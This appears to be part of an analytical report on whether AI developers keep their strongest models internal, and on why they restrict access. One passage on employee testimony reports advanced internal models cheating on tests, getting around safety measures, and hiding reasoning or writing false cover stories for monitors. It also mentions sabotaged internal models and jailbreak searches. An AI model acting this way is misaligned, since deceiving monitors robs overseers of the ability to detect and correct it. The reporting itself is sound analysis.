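How well a restriction works therefore depends a good deal on who is excluded. A large AI company can copy a public model or train its own, and a criminal group may be able to buy or steal access. For a small firm that follows the rules, the most capable models have been about as hard to get as the rules suggest, because it has to wait until someone releases an equivalent. In cybersecurity, that has recently taken months rather than years.

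## Models that companies keep for internal use

Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview, but nobody outside a company can use its internal-only models. If the strongest models are internal, the broad version of the claim is true in one sense, because the most capable models in existence are also the hardest to get. There is fairly good evidence that the strongest models are internal. But every model is internal for a while before its launch, so showing that a company is holding one back takes more evidence.

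### The olympiad model

In 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The company released GPT-5 that August, but not the olympiad model. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) said that the public would wait months for it, and that such waits were not unusual. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had each spent months in internal safety testing, evaluation and refinement before release.

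They expected the gap between internal and public models to widen. Once a model can do the work of engineers and researchers, a company that sells it gives its competitors the same help. The company might do better to keep the model and use it to build the next one, in which case the public might never get some important systems. Their modest example from the time was Google, which had an internal-only coding assistant trained on its own data and used AI to generate over a quarter of its new code.

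The olympiad result shows only that OpenAI had a model with exceptional mathematical skill. GPT-5 may have been better at most other tasks.

Companies also have many internal models that are not frontier models. Delaney and Acharya mention that in July 2025 a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal language models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Most were presumably experiments, variants or old versions.

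### Preparation and withholding

If a company improves its models at a steady rate and tests each one for three months before selling it, its newest internal model will be about three months ahead of the one it is launching, even if it never withholds anything. At the two rates of progress estimated for Anthropic's models, 15.5 and 28.8 points a year on the company's own index, that lead would be about 4 to 7 points.

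The best sign that a company is withholding a model is a public decision not to release it. A release delay well beyond the usual few months would also suggest withholding, especially if the company gave a reason. So would selling a newer model while keeping an older, stronger one internal, although companies also abandon experiments that would make poor products or cost too much to run.

By these standards, OpenAI's Astra was a model in preparation. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" (Willison, 2026). When it paused some of its work on Astra a week later, it said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI launched Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it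 to paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. The public therefore waited about five weeks after OpenAI first showed what the model could do. OpenAI must have had the model before then, so its lead over the public was longer than that.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it called Mythos 5 "the most capable model we have ever trained". Any customer could buy that model in the form of Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, it was not keeping a stronger finished model from the public, though one may already have been in training.

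### Anthropic's Model 2

That had changed by 14 August, when Anthropic disclosed a stronger model in a 186-page risk report. The company called it "Model 2" and said staff used it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally," Anthropic wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and does not intend to release.

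Model 2 is the clearest case of withholding, because Anthropic stated its decision not to release it and the model was better than anything on sale. The word "currently" leaves the company room to change its mind, and "exploratory" suggests that it never built Model 2 as a product. But its staff used the model heavily, so it was more than a discarded experiment.

Model 2 is also the only internal model with a published estimate of its lead in months. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) puts Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index and equates that with about a month of progress. Anthropic's own report covered events up to 15 July, about five weeks after Mythos 5's launch. At the slower of the two rates above, Anthropic's models would have gained about 1.5 points in those five weeks, so on this measure Model 2 was about as strong as one would expect the company's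 newest internal model to be at that date.

thezvi suspects that the index understates the lead, because Anthropic may not have given an internal model all the general skills that a product needs. Another test, of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, points the same way. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also warned that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements, so any lead is getting harder to measure. Even so, the company judged the improvement to be smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

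The reason for keeping Model 2 internal is less clear. thezvi suggests it could be highly specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic might not want to speed up its rivals. Anthropic mentioned none of these reasons in its statement to Axios.

Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic launched updated versions of Fable and Mythos less than three weeks after the disclosure. Without a score for Model 2 on public benchmarks, outsiders can't tell whether those versions matched it. If they did, customers lost very little by not having Model 2. If they were weaker, Anthropic was selling newer models while keeping a stronger one internal, which would be better evidence of withholding.

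### Mathematical results

Mathematics offers some of the best public evidence of what unreleased models can do, because a computer can check a proof even when nobody outside the company can use the model that found it. Developers have been much less precise about which model they used than about the proofs themselves.

| Result | Date in 2026 | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | July | Claude Fable 5, on general sale |
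| Ten results in mathematics and computer science | August | An internal version of Astra, released in September |
| Better bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function | August | An "unreleased research version of Claude" |
| Navier–Stokes proof | September | An unreleased OpenAI model, stronger than Astra |
| OpenAI's collection of 722 papers | October | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | November | "Claude"; an unreleased research version, according to Axios |
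| Counterexample to the invariant subspace problem | December | An internal Claude research model |

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is the best evidence that a company had a model stronger than its newest product. On 8 September, five days after launching Astra, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described that model as more powerful than Astra. According to Scientific American, OpenAI developed the proof over the weekend after the launch. OpenAI therefore had a stronger model within days of launching Astra, and probably on launch day.

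The model's share of the credit for that proof is disputed. The mathematician Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied the rumours about the proof's origins. He said the internal model had independently solved a related problem by totally different means, but the full proof did use a method similar to theirs. If their ideas helped the model, the proof is weaker evidence of how far ahead it was.

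OpenAI released 722 papers in October, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), but there is little evidence about the model used to produce them. In *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report of 24 November, Mills (2026) wrote that an unreleased OpenAI model "helped generate" proofs for hundreds of problems, but she did not name the model or compare it with Astra. The number of papers is also a poor measure of the model's capability, because it depends on how much computing power OpenAI used.

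The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is the most famous of these problems. Accounts of its proof describe the model differently. Alpöge's note names only "Claude", with no version. Rubinstein, who confirmed the proof by computer, likewise refers to "Anthropic's Claude" in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mills identified the model as an unreleased "research" version. She is probably right, since Anthropic had credited an "unreleased research version of Claude" with an earlier proof that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from 41.6%.

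Alpöge dates the first steps of the proof to 6 October and says he guided Claude to the right setting before it "far outpaced" him. The result therefore came from an expert and a model working together for weeks, and it is hard to know how far a Fable customer with the same expertise would have got.

Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on 2 December and credited it to an internal Claude research model, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

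Models kept for internal use aren't always stronger than public ones. Anthropic produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with a general-purpose internal research model that it described as "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1". A team of agents wrote the proof in a little under two weeks, using about six billion output tokens. That much output would cost about $240,000 at the public price of Fable 5.2, which for most people would have been a bigger obstacle than access to the model.

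A public model, Fable 5, has also produced a major result. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used it in July to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old idea that mathematicians had believed to be true. A breakthrough alone therefore doesn't show that a company used an unreleased model.

Measuring the lead of internal models over released ones would require giving both the same problems, budget and human help. The closest comparison is in biology, where Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 made seven open-source models up to 2.5 times faster. An internal research model then sped up more than 30 models about fourfold on average in just under four weeks. This suggests a real lead, but Anthropic called the Mythos work an early result, so the internal model may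 have benefited from more time and from what the team had already learned.

### What employees told Axios

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the technical problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

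Their main worry was controlling the models. Training rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at passing by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Researchers rely on a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees with direct knowledge of the issue feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

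An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers how its own staff use models. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

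Some evidence supports Anthropic's point about internal use. Mills attributes the July break-in at Hugging Face to unreleased models. A developer may run an internal-only model at large scale and give it access to important systems. Delaney and Acharya made a similar argument a year earlier, warning that a flawed or sabotaged internal model could corrupt its successors.

More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, so the debate is very likely real. Named executives had also said similar things in public. In August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a newsletter that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But people who worry about a model are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than colleagues who don't, so the sources may not reflect opinion across either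 company.

The testimony is much weaker evidence of how large the lead is, because it gives no score or number of months for "far more powerful". That description is hard to reconcile with the 1.5-point gap for Model 2, although that figure describes one company in July and the gap may have grown by November. A breakthrough in mathematics could also make an internal model seem further ahead in general than it is.

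The sources also don't describe a settled policy. Employees who think a model is unsafe today may expect to release it once they have better safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra. It would be better evidence of a permanent change if either company publicly decided to stop selling its frontier models, or if several models in a row were still internal after a year.

Some of the people Mills spoke to saw a compromise in which companies would keep their strongest models internal, and outsiders would benefit from them through products for business, science and mathematics. Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, already works somewhat like this.

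## Why developers restrict a model: safety, cost, rivalry and publicity

Developers usually say they restrict a model because people could misuse it. Competitors and critics have suggested other reasons: the model costs too much to run, the developer wants to protect it from rivals, or the restriction is good publicity. Several of these can be true at once, but they would lead to different patterns of access and affect how long any link between capability and restriction lasts. If strong models are hard to get mainly because they are expensive to run, access should widen as they get cheaper, however dangerous they are.

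### Safety rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework, a voluntary policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the protections a model needs if it has them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For such a model, Anthropic promises classifiers, continual testing for jailbreaks and tighter security around the weights. It also plans to exempt trusted users from the classifiers. This arrangement closely resembles the split between Fable and Mythos in biology.

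The higher threshold covers models that could replace a specialist whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Only a few hundred such specialists exist in the world. At that level, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, but it does not promise to limit who can buy the model.

The policy's closest equivalent to a general capability threshold is its threshold for automated research. A model passes it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The company's plans focus on security research, logging all important internal development work, and testing its models for harmful tendencies. Here too, they do not include turning customers away.

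OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" level if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Under Google's September 2025 framework, a model reaches the threshold if it would help with major cyberattacks enough to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. As Anterola and colleagues point out, OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do and Google's on the damage it would add, so the same model can reach one threshold and not the other.

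The damage also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues express this as

expected harm under a release = s × expected harm under general API access

where s measures how exposed the model is. It equals 1 when anyone can use the model through an API, falls below 1 when access is gated, and can exceed 1 when the weights are public. Suppose a model on general sale would add $2 billion of harm a year, and its developer will tolerate $1 billion. The developer can restrict access until s falls to 0.5, or leave the model on general sale with safeguards that halve the harm. On this reasoning, access tightens as models become more dangerous unless safeguards improve just as fast. Anterola and colleagues chose their own values of s for illustration and do not intend the calculation to decide releases.

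Developers following safety rules can therefore be expected to restrict models in particular domains and release them more widely once safeguards work. That fits the safeguards on security and biology requests, and Anthropic's decision to sell Fable two months after it restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI similarly matched the safeguards on each GPT-5.6 model to that model's capabilities. If a classifier flags possible misuse in a higher-risk case, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks.

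The frameworks are less useful for explaining who gets access. Anthropic and OpenAI each made a decision about access that their written rules did not dictate. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, although its policy at the time had no threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general sale about a month after saying it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its policy.

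Anthropic's policy also takes rivals' actions into account. The company used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It dropped that promise, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI considers other developers through "marginal risk", roughly the risk a model adds to what is already available. If developers reason this way, restrictions should depend on a model's lead over public alternatives and end when others catch up. That would help explain why access to a given level of cybersecurity skill has widened within months.

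### A developer that restricts by size

SAGEA, a small developer, openly ties access to a model's general capability. In March 2026 it released three versions of a language model optimised for South Asian languages. *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (Jha, Paudel and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy of "capability-proportional governance", under which access shifts from open distribution to licensed and monitored channels as a model's capability and potential for misuse increase.

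| Version | Parameters | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 billion | Weights open to anyone |
| Mid | 10 billion | Licence, or hosted access through an API |
| High | 27 billion | Licence, or a waiting list for the API |

SAGEA may also ask applicants about their intended use, location and protections against abuse. Within this one family, SAGEA deliberately makes stronger models harder to get.

The policy withholds little from the public because none of the three versions is a frontier model. The largest scored below Qwen2-VL 72B, an open-weight model, on all five visual benchmarks that Jha and colleagues report. They also built Celer on an undisclosed model whose weights were already open. A company that only wanted licence fees could have chosen the same tiers, since customers generally pay more for a larger model. Celer shows that at least one developer has adopted the rule, but it is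 weak evidence of how developers treat dangerous models.

### Cost and scarce computing

Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2, a stronger model, costs 68% less, at $8 and $40. Over the same months, Anthropic went from giving a few dozen organisations access to its best model to selling a version of it to everyone. One would expect this if cost had been the obstacle to wider release.

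The best evidence for the cost explanation is a draft Anthropic blog post that leaked in March. The draft, which The Information quoted, described Mythos as "a large, compute-intensive model" that was very expensive to serve, and said Anthropic would have to make it "much more efficient before any general release". When Anthropic explained in April what had to happen before it could offer such models widely, it emphasised safeguards.

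Anthropic was also short of computing power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), published five days before the Mythos announcement, reported that the company's servers were not keeping up with demand and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. During such a shortage, a company that runs a model pays for electricity and hardware and also gives up the business it could have done by using the chips for something else. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* stresses this second cost. A chip running Mythos for a new customer could not serve an Opus customer who was already hitting limits.

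A comment on *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, a LessWrong forum post, predicted that the cost of Mythos tokens would fall by the end of 2026 as new chips came into use. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a theory that large new computing deals made the June release possible, but presents it as only one of several.

Cost probably contributed to the delay between April and June. It's hard to say how much, because Anthropic was building safeguards in the same weeks, and either could have been the last thing it was waiting for. The price comparison doesn't settle this, since it covers April to November and access widened most in June.

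A shortage of computing power does not explain the form the restriction took. A company that cannot serve everyone can raise its prices, cap usage or run a waiting list, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. It does not need to choose customers for their role in protecting important software, or to turn away an independent security researcher who is willing to pay. Anthropic did offer its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, but this is weak evidence that it had enough computing power to serve the public. The credits were worth about half a percent of a year's sales, which had reached an annualised $19 billion by the end of February, according to The Information.

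Today's prices are stronger evidence against cost as a reason for restricting access. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same price, yet only vetted users can buy Mythos. Cost may have been a factor in April, but it cannot explain this difference in access. Google's restricted security models come from its cheaper Flash line, so cost is probably not why they are restricted either.

### Rivals and customers

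A developer that fears copying would probably keep its weights private but still sell hosted access, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do with their flagship models. A developer worried about safety would probably also keep its weights private, so the two motives are hard to tell apart from private weights alone. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is a more informative case. Alibaba withheld its weights even though the model scored no higher than one whose weights the company had already published, and a commercial motive explains that better than a safety concern does.

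Keeping a model's weights private doesn't prevent distillation, so a developer worried enough about copying might also limit sales. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, but in June it put Fable 5 on general sale with a classifier meant to catch such attempts. It seems to have decided that gaining customers was worth the risk of copying.

The income from those customers gives developers a strong reason to release a model quickly. In the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, a company with annual sales of $19 billion takes in about $3.3 billion. If selling Mythos to everyone had raised that by 5%, the delay would have cost Anthropic roughly $160 million, assuming it had the chips to serve them. This commercial pressure explains why most flagships since 2023 have gone on sale immediately. It also makes a long restriction more informative,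 because the developer gives up money by keeping it in place.

Selective access might also have commercial benefits. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A developer that chooses which security firms get the best tools has a good deal of influence over their industry, and could use it to reward customers or investors. Amazon and Google, two of the launch partners in Project Glasswing, have invested in Anthropic.

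Both companies also run cloud services and maintain software that many others depend on, so they would have been obvious choices even if they had not invested. Google also competes directly with Anthropic, so it would have been strange to admit it on the first day if Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview mainly to keep it from rivals.

### Publicity

In April 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's warnings about Mythos a form of marketing. OpenAI had faced a similar accusation over GPT-2 seven years earlier. The argument is that when a company calls its model too dangerous to release, it also tells customers and investors that it has built something extraordinary. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the same point about warnings of human extinction.

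Altman ran Anthropic's main competitor, and about two weeks later OpenAI restricted a model for similar reasons, limiting the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) quoted a source who said the model was roughly as capable as Mythos. OpenAI was still selling ordinary GPT-5.5 to everyone, so Altman could consistently object to how much Anthropic was withholding. But it's harder for OpenAI to maintain that restricting such a model is only a stunt.

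Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, had less of a commercial stake. His article *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who suspected the claims were "overhyped", partly because outsiders could not test the model. When Fable 5 went on sale in June, Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the April warnings and that Mythos was suddenly "no longer too dangerous to release". In his view, the company had simply "tacked some guardrails on".

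The timing gives Marcus's argument some support, because only a week before the launch Anthropic had written that it did not yet have adequate safeguards. But Anthropic did not release the part it had called dangerous. With its safeguards on, Fable 5 was about as good at security tasks as Opus 4.8, which was already on sale, and the company kept Mythos 5 for approved users. If the restriction had been a publicity stunt, it should have ended when it stopped making news, but Anthropic still vets Mythos users eight months after the first announcement.

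Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, argued on the day of the announcement that the restriction was justified, though he conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). He was persuaded partly by Anthropic's test on flaws in the Firefox browser, in which Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Willison also traced the OpenBSD flaw Anthropic had publicised and confirmed that the code around the fix was about 27 years old.

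He also quoted maintainers of Linux and curl, who said that AI-written security reports, until recently mostly worthless, had become accurate and very numerous. That change came before Mythos Preview was available outside a small group, so most of those reports must have come from models anyone could use. The reports are good evidence that AI had become dangerous in cybersecurity, but they do not show that Mythos Preview needed tighter restrictions than the models already on sale. The Firefox test is more direct evidence on that question, although Anthropic ran it.

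Independent evidence mostly supports Anthropic on exploits. AISI called Mythos Preview "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving quickly. In its June review, Epoch AI put the model seven months ahead of trend on benchmarks that mostly measure exploit development. Much of that lead came from newer, harder tests. On several older tests, the best models were already close to the maximum score, which made Mythos Preview look less exceptional than it was. The size of its lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain because the two models' 90% intervals overlap; GPT-5.5's is 1 to 5 months ahead of trend.

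The same review lends more support to sceptics when it comes to finding flaws. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. That would still save human reviewers a lot of time, but it is a more modest claim than the one that got the most attention in April. Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities were more than hype and that, if they became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

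Other commentators took positions in between. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responded to complaints that his explainer video had been too alarmist and put himself at "50/50". Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, written after Fable 5's release, accepted that the cautious roll-out had been justified, because Fable seemed so much better than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. But an impression of general quality is weak evidence about security skills, especially in a product that passes many security requests to another model.

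Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives a broader reply to the charge of marketing. He argues that researchers outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside them. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. He adds that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that scaring the public would be a very stupid way to sell a product. The US government's order against Fable and Mythos in June gives some support to that last argument, since being seen as dangerous lost Anthropic nearly three weeks of sales.

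Alexander is defending warnings about extinction in general, but sincere people can still exaggerate what a particular product can do. A company can also restrict a model for good reasons and then use the attention to promote itself. Publicity may better explain why Anthropic announced Mythos Preview so prominently than why it restricted the model. If Anthropic had only wanted to keep the model from attackers, it could have shared it quietly with partners, although so many organisations would have struggled to keep the secret.

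The table sets out what each explanation predicts and the evidence that best tests it.

| Explanation | Predicted access | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Restrictions on dangerous skills, easing once safeguards work | Fable on general sale while Anthropic vets Mythos users | Written thresholds did not decide who could use Mythos Preview or Astra |
| Cost and scarce computing | Few users at first, more as prices fall | Leaked draft on efficiency; price down 68% by November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cost the same |
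| Fear of copying | Private weights, hosted access on sale | Qwen3-Max; closed flagships at three US developers | Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their flagships' weights |
| Income from customers | General release as soon as possible | Most flagships since 2023 on sale at launch | Nine weeks without a public Mythos-class model |
| Publicity | Loud warnings, then release once attention fades | Fable on sale two months after the warnings | Vetting for Mythos continues; outside tests found a real jump in exploit skills |
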